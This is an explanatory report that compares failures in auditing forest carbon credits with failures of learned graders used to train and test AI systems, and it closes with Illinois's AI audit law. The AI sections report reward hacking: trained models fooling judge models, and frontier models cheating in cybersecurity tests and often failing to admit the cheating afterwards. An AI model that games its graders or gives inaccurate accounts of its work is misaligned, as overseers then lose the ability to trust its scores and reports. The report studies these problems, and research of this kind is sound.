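Verra replied that the sample mixes very different failures. The cookstove cases involve alleged fraud by a developer's former chief executive, whom US authorities have charged. Verra suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. It blames the forest protection failures on old rules that it has since replaced. By its count, four auditors were responsible for most of the faulty project validations. This is consistent with 21 firms having approved at least one project, but Verra does not report the four firms' market share. If they validate most of its projects, they would account for most of the faulty ones even if they were no worse than their competitors.

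Verra also noted that the 95 projects are less than 4% of its total, but the size of the sample does not show that the rest are sound. The synthesis of 44 forest projects by Swinfield and colleagues is a better guide to the rest, because the researchers did not select projects for overclaiming. Most of the projects they could test were over-credited, and every one of those had passed an audit.

On the conflict of interest, Verra argued that whoever wants a certificate usually pays for the audit, including in finance and food safety, and that supervision is what matters. Its staff review every audit, and since 2024 it has scored auditors on consistency and accuracy and can suspend those that do badly.

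The REDD-Monitor blog post *Caveat emptor* reproduces the two authors' replies to Verra and IAVVB. They say that a conflict of interest does not disappear because it is common, and that Verra's fees give it one too. They add that it does not matter whether fraud, mistakes or bad assumptions caused the over-crediting, because auditors approved the credits in every case. They respond to IAVVB's accusation of selective sampling by saying that they never presented the 95 projects as typical.

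Their answer is enough to refute the claim that an audit guarantees a credit. But the right remedy depends on the cause. An independent auditor might have caught the cookstove fraud, but would have had to approve a forest baseline that followed the old rules.

### Satellite estimates against audited figures

The preprint *An integrity assessment of global forest carbon offset projects* (An, Nie and colleagues) compares audited figures from tree-planting and forest-management projects with satellite estimates. It excludes projects that sell credits for avoided deforestation because those depend on complicated baselines. The comparison therefore covers only how much carbon was on the land, which auditors should be able to check.

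The study started with 665 projects in six crediting programmes and ended with 154 in four. Most of the others had not completed registration by the end of 2021 or had not received credits. But the study also excluded 145 registered projects because their documents were missing or their boundary maps were missing, incomplete or inconsistent. Outsiders cannot check a project's audit without knowing the forest's boundaries.

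For each remaining project, the team trained a random forest on at least 10,000 of GEDI's laser measurements, with radar and optical images, terrain and climate as inputs. The audited figures were on average 121% higher than the satellite estimates. The gap was smallest for forest-management projects at the Climate Action Reserve, one of the registries that serve California's programme. In the team's figures for 2021, the gap averaged 27% there, about 60% at ACR, and 170% or more at both Verra and the UN's Clean Development Mechanism.

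Random error in the satellite model is unlikely to explain such a large average gap. The team estimates that the true carbon in a project lies between 0.74 and 1.54 times the satellite figure. Even if every project were at the top of that range, the audited figures would be 44% too high on average. On paper, the auditing rules also allow little error, since most of the methods require carbon stocks to be accurate to within 5% or 10% at 90% confidence.

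A systematic error is harder to rule out. The team counted only carbon on land that a global map classified as forest, and such a map can easily miss young plantations and scattered trees. Fourteen of the 58 Verra projects belong to TIST, which works with small farmers who plant trees on their own land. The satellite method may leave out many of those trees. Percentages also make small differences between estimates look large in young plantations. If an auditor accepts 20 tonnes per hectare where the satellite model finds 5, the excess is 300%, although the difference is only 15 tonnes per hectare.

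On the other hand, biomass models tend to overestimate carbon in thin forest, which would make audits of young plantations look too strict. The researchers found that their model agreed closely with airborne lidar at 24 forest sites (an R² of 0.94), but agreement in established forest is weak evidence that the model works on newly planted land. The preprint's findings are good reason to send field crews to the projects with the largest gaps, but they do not establish that auditors accepted twice as much carbon as was there.

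### The trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on their clients comes from research on industrial pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year.

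The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year and barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

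The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning; and
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

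Near the end of the trial, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The results for particulate pollution, such as soot and dust, show what auditors had been doing.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors were evidently inventing readings just inside the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the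 trial.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This partly reflects a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 0.5% of readings reduces the figure to 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Gujarat's regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but it did in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to honest reports mainly where those reports could lead to a serious penalty.

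Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a research summary of the trial.

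### Random assignment for forest audits

In 2024 the rating agency Renoster proposed a similar system for Verra, with randomly assigned auditors, a global fund to pay them and bonuses for finding excess credits. Verra declined the proposals. According to Mongabay, Verra argued that using an auditor from outside the region could double the cost of an audit. Transparency International U.S. also recommends random assignment, as well as disclosure of failed audits and penalties for auditors that repeatedly approve over-credited projects.

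The cost is a reasonable concern for small projects, but a registry could avoid much of it by choosing auditors at random from those who work in the region. In Gujarat, the price of an audit also nearly doubled, and most of the increase paid for work auditors had previously skipped.

Repeat checks would work well for tree measurements and past clearing if they came soon after the audit, because trees grow and loggers move elsewhere.

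A second auditor cannot remeasure a baseline, because it is a forecast. If the rules allow forecasts of both 10 and 20 hectares, an honest auditor can approve either. Rewarding auditors for agreeing with each other would make this worse, since the developer's own figure is the easiest one for them to agree on. A bonus for finding excess credits, as Renoster proposed, would encourage auditors to look harder but would also pay them to exaggerate.

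A registry could instead have an independently assigned auditor run every forecasting model that the rules permit and report the full range of results. In the earlier example of a project under the method VM0007, the permitted forecasts supported anything from 0 to 64,800 credits over ten years. An audit that only confirmed the developer's choice would not reveal this range. If the registry had the full range, it could issue credits from the lower end.

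### What rating agencies add

Rating agencies assess projects independently of the registry. BeZero Carbon describes its rating as an opinion on how likely a credit is to represent a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided or removed. Perspectives Climate Group (2023), a consultancy, compared BeZero, Calyx Global, Sylvera and Renoster. Of the four, Renoster relied most on algorithms and tried to limit human judgment.

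Learned models suit part of this work. An agency can map clearing inside a project and on similar land outside it without the developer's permission, and repeat the analysis every year. It can catch a developer who reports 5 hectares of clearing when 50 were cleared. Selective logging is much harder to detect, because the loss is often smaller than the error of the biomass maps. An agency also has to estimate the baseline, usually from comparison land, so its rating has the same weaknesses as the matched controls that researchers use.

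Agencies can give the same project very different ratings. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, commissioned a comparison of their ratings and summarised it in *Rating the Raters* (2023). According to Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims*, Sylvera gave one avoided-deforestation project in the Amazon its high "Tier 1" rating, while BeZero gave it a C and Calyx Global a D. That part of the study covered only three projects, so it cannot establish how often the agencies disagree across the market.

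Ratings disagree partly because they measure different things. Perspectives Climate Group found no accepted definition of a good credit, and Calyx Global (2026) says it scores the risk of non-additionality separately from the risk of over-crediting. Ratings of companies' environmental and social records have a similar problem. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, cited in *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026), found correlations of only 38% to 71% between agencies and attributed 56% of the divergence to differences in measurement.

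Rating agencies can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose two agencies each judge 80% of projects correctly as good or bad, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of projects. If both start using the same forest map and make the same mistakes, they will agree on every project and still be wrong about 20% of them.

The agencies sell their reports to prospective buyers, so they have less reason than auditors to please developers. Evidence from bond markets suggests that who pays an agency can affect its ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two bond-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

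A rating agency paid by buyers can still have a conflict of interest, because buyers that already hold credits would rather not see them downgraded. Developers also care more about ratings than they used to. S&P Global's *Ratings agencies' roles in carbon removal technologies growing; shaping demand, pricing* (2025) reports that market participants see a high rating as a prerequisite for engineered carbon-removal projects and that ratings affect revenue. If forest ratings have the same effect, developers will have a reason to choose land that scores well in an agency's model, just as they choose land that does well under a registry's rules.

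Rating agencies also cannot cancel credits. A poor rating can lower a credit's price in the voluntary market. But in a compliance market, any credit the regulator accepts covers a full tonne of emissions whatever its rating, so a company that only wants to comply may buy the cheapest.

### When overclaiming pays

Detecting an overclaim deters developers only if they lose enough by it. Suppose an overclaim is worth $1 million. A developer that is caught must give up the $1 million and pay a $4 million fine. If p is the chance of detection, the expected profit in millions of dollars is:

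(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

Overclaiming credits is profitable on average unless the chance of detection is at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the fine. If the fine is four times the gain, that threshold is 20%. If there is no fine and the registry only cancels the excess credits at the developer's expense, the expected profit is the gain multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection, so overclaiming pays at any detection rate below 100%.

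Developers can do even better if they have sold the credits and can keep the money, as happened at Kariba, because they then lose only the fine.

| Fine | Detection needed if the developer gives up the gain | Detection needed if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No rate is enough |
| $1 million | 50% | 100% |
| $4 million | 20% | 25% |
| $9 million | 10% | 11% |

Late detection weakens the deterrent. If the registry discovers the overclaim after ten years and the developer discounts future losses at 5% a year, the $4 million fine needs a detection rate of 33% instead of 20% to deter overclaiming.

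Random re-checks can reach such rates only if they are good at finding errors. If a registry re-checks 20% of claims and each re-check has an 80% chance of catching an overclaim, the registry detects 16% of overclaims, and the fine must be at least $5.25 million. A developer that repeats the same overclaim at five successive audits has a 58% chance of being caught at least once.

The calculation is similar for auditors. Suppose an auditor would lose $200,000 in future work from a client by rejecting a bad claim, and $1 million if it were suspended for approving one. Approving the claim is more profitable unless the chance of suspension is at least 20%. Under random assignment, the auditor loses no future work by rejecting a claim, so even a small chance of suspension is a reason to be honest. Giles says that all four auditors that approved Kariba are still working.

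Large fines are only fair when the evidence is reliable. Field plots can show that a developer has reported trees that don't exist, but evidence about baselines is much weaker. Suppose a developer honestly claims 5 hectares of avoided clearing in the hypothetical project, where the controls should lose 10 hectares but are as inaccurate as those in Pachama's test. If the registry fined everyone whose claim was at least twice the estimate from controls, this developer would have about a 30% chance of being fined after one year. Assuming independent errors, five years of data would reduce the chance to 13%, which is still far too high for a $4 million fine.

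A fine also normally requires a breach of the rules. A developer that picks the most generous baseline forecast the rules allow has broken none, so it faces effectively no chance of a fine, even if the forecast was clearly wrong. Fines therefore suit false measurements and fraud. For baselines, a registry has to take the choice away from the developer or make someone liable for excess credits regardless of fault.

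Liability without fault works only if the registry can collect the money. A developer can set up a separate company for each project, pay out the revenue and leave nothing to recover. Gujarat's regulator made some polluting factories post a bank guarantee against future violations. A carbon registry could require the same of developers, or hold back part of the revenue until it has compared the baseline with later clearing. Either measure would make it even harder for developers to finance a project's early years.

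Buyers could be liable instead. A refinery that had to replace excess credits would have a reason it now lacks to pay for strict audits and avoid poorly rated projects. It would also have a reason to dispute every later finding that its credits were excessive.

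## Learned models that grade AI systems

AI developers also use learned models to grade their systems. They train the systems to earn high scores from these graders, and they advertise results on tests that often use such graders. As in forest crediting, a grader can be accurate on ordinary cases and still fail on the cases that earn the highest scores. Researchers can measure this failure more directly than over-crediting, because many of the questions they ask AI systems have known answers.

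### Reward models and judge models

A reward model is a language model that a developer has modified to output a single number, a score for an answer. To produce its training data, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The usual formula converts a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

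A lead of two points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the model's parameters until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

A judge model is an ordinary language model that needs no such training. The developer gives it a question, an answer and written instructions, and asks it for a grade. The instructions can be as simple as a yes-or-no question about whether the final answer is correct.

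Developers use graders of both kinds in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the AI system produces n answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts the system's parameters after each batch of answers so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

### Rising scores and falling quality

The best-known early measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, then optimised a language model against the small ones and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n selection, the true score followed a simple curve:

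true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

Part of the problem is that selecting for high scores also selects for random error, as with California's regional averages. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent random error, and the two vary equally, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is error. But this kind of error cannot make quality fall as scores rise, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers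 that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after adding more no longer improves the answer.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A system gives one of three answers.

| Answer | How often it appears | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

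The grader ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would appear useful in a test on typical output. It overrates only C, which rarely appears. But a developer who draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score will eventually find C.

| Answers drawn | Average score of the answer kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
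| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Not every faulty grader produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a grader that adds the same constant to every score still ranks answers correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. But a forest baseline that is always 10 hectares too high creates false credits every year. Constant errors are also a problem for safety tests with a fixed pass mark.

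### Measurements from 2026

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems. A judge model rated each solution without seeing the right answer, and the reward was higher the more strongly it rated the solution as correct. Wang then tested the models on 200 problems held back from training. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps.

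| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| None (reward for correct answers) | – | 61% → 65% |

Acceptance rose under every judge in the table, but accuracy never did. The last row shows that the model could have improved, by 5.4 percentage points in a larger test with 500 problems. Within a family of judges, the larger ones were harder to fool. But the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 22% of wrong solutions before training and 54% by the end, so a check before training would have badly understated its error rate. It accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last sum. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment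 cannot show how often the largest judges fail.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same pattern in legal reasoning. Over three early checkpoints, the average score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-back questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

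Training a reward model on more human comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. A formula based on log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape.

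A judge's error rate also depends on what the developer uses it for. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5, a model from August 2025, score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which developers often consider good enough. But picking the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks would have. Much of the correlation came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave two thirds of pairs the same score. Similarly, a forest map that distinguishes dense forest from thin can still miss a small change within a single project.

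When Landesberg had the judge compare two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the answers in the same pairs separately. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier.

### Cheating by current systems

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the job. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in tests of cybersecurity skill, counting any banned or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran each model 475 times and found cheating in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though AISI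 thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

Cheating rates vary much more among newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, lists a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from the same tracker of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test covers 25 scenarios, and the company runs each variant five times. AISI and Gray Swan use different tasks and definitions, so their rates are not comparable. Differences this large within one test suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also concluded that training methods strongly affect cheating.

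These tests measure many kinds of forbidden shortcuts, so they are only indirect evidence about learned graders. But even a low rate of cheating can distort results. If a system cheats in 10% of runs and always passes when it does, and 30% of its honest runs pass, then 27% of its passes are false.

### The case for automated graders

Training produces more answers than people could grade. Even Wang's small experiment produced 64 solutions per step, or 9,600 in 150 steps. An automated grader can also apply the same instructions to every answer, and an outsider with access to it can repeat the grading.

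Some judge models agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses for harmfulness without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's agreement with the researchers was 0.786, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.807. The sample included responses from different stages of training, which makes it a better test than ordinary output. But the judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the researchers did, so the researchers used its scores to track changes over time, not to measure absolute levels of harmfulness.

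The problem can affect human graders too. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Developers can also repair a grader during training by collecting new human comparisons of the system's latest answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a fixed amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β × d × log k to the true score. Going from two rounds to four therefore helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the gains as diminishing.

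Another option is to give the grader information that the trained system lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge receives a source text and a scoring guide, while the system receives only the question. Scores rose on both the training questions and questions held back from training. A judge model produced both sets of scores, so they are weak evidence that the answers improved, and the researchers do not treat the judge's reliability as settled. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgments that were not used in training. A carbon certifier does much the same when it measures new field plots after the developer has submitted a map.

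### Strategic classification

Forest owners mostly profit from a model's errors by choosing which land to enrol, whereas training an AI system against a learned grader changes the answers being graded. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard theory of how people alter what a classifier measures. Its example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

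In the formal version, a player called Jury publishes a rule, and a player called Contestant can then alter the input but incurs a penalty for doing so. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever the penalty is less than 2. Jury scores a point when the decision is right for the original input.

Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books. At a cost of 0.02 per extra book, a family will buy up to 99 to get in, so a cutoff of 100 admits any family that already owns at least one book. If the school raises the cutoff to 199, only families that started with at least 100 books will get in. The school then admits the families it wanted, but many of them have wasted money on books.

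This remedy works only if faking is hard. If every alteration costs less than 2, a rule that accepts anything at all will end up accepting everyone. A language model can easily reword a wrong answer to sound convincing, so a stricter pass mark does little good unless the grader checks something that is hard to fake.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design near-optimal rules when costs are as simple as the price of books. With more general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that it is hard even to find a rule that no small change would improve.

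Keeping the rule secret helps only for a while, because it can leak and outsiders can work it out from the decisions based on it. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data. Developers can learn far less from its published scores than from the thousands of graded answers in a training run.

The theory fits AI training imperfectly because it treats every change as gaming. Developers train a system in order to change its answers, and they want wrong answers to become right ones.

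### Forests and AI systems compared

| | Forest credits | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone observe the truth? | Yes for standing carbon, never for the baseline | Yes for maths and many programming tasks; a matter of judgment for essays or advice |
| Number of attempts | A few properties or forecasts, with years between audits | Thousands of graded answers in one training run |
| Selecting or changing cases | Mostly selecting land, data and models | Training changes the answers; developers can also select which results to publish |
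| Who picks the grader? | Registries or governments set the rules, and sellers often choose within them | Developers in training; outside testers in their own tests |
| How fast do errors come to light? | Often after years | Quickly where right answers exist, perhaps never elsewhere |

The more attempts someone can choose from, the more they can gain from a grader's errors. Suppose the errors are random with standard deviation s, and all the cases are equally good. An owner who enrols selectively, as in the California example, gains 0.8s on average, while someone who keeps the best of 100 attempts gains 2.5s. With 60,000 attempts, the largest number Gao and colleagues used, the gain is about 4.3s.

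The analogy is weakest for training. Training uses gradient descent, in which software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, changes all of them slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. A landowner cannot do this against a biomass map, because they can only choose among existing forests, and altering one takes years. The map's errors therefore stay within the range that real forests produce, whereas training can generate answers unlike any the grader was built for. This makes forest credits a poor guide to how far a grader can fail under training, though they are still useful for understanding what selection does to an accurate model.

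Incentives can make the problem less severe in AI. Unlike a refinery buying offsets, an AI developer usually wants a product that works, since customers will notice if it doesn't, so it has a reason to fix the grader it trains against. The conflict of interest in carbon markets is closer to that of a developer who publishes test scores to sell a system or vouches for its safety.

Checking whether an answer is right also requires no baseline. But a claim that a system will behave safely in untested situations is a forecast. Like a deforestation forecast, it can pass every test on past data and still be wrong.

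### Audits of AI developers in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law otherwise largely follows California's and New York's. The audit requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

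Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, public reports and truthful statements about catastrophic risk. The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds for deciding when a model could cause a catastrophe. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed a weak framework, just as carbon auditors approved inflated baselines that followed weak rules. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could expose a framework that the developer does not follow in practice. But the report does not have to include a fresh run of the developer's safety tests. AISI found that models often fail to admit cheating, which gives auditors good reason to examine records of what the systems did.

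In Illinois, the developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings, but the auditor still relies on its client for next year's contract, as in carbon markets. The state does not require the random assignment or central fund used in the Gujarat trial. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). That comparison is not entirely reassuring, since experiments have found self-serving bias among financial auditors too.

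Illinois could build on its existing law to adopt part of the Gujarat design. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the state will already charge large developers fees to cover its administrative costs, and lawmakers could add a levy to pay for auditors that the state assigns. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified firms, though. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Latham & Watkins expects few qualified firms at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience.

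Outsiders will have limited means of checking the auditor's work. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

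The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue. If breaking the rules is worth more than the fine and the company keeps the gain, the fine would not deter it even if auditors caught every violation.
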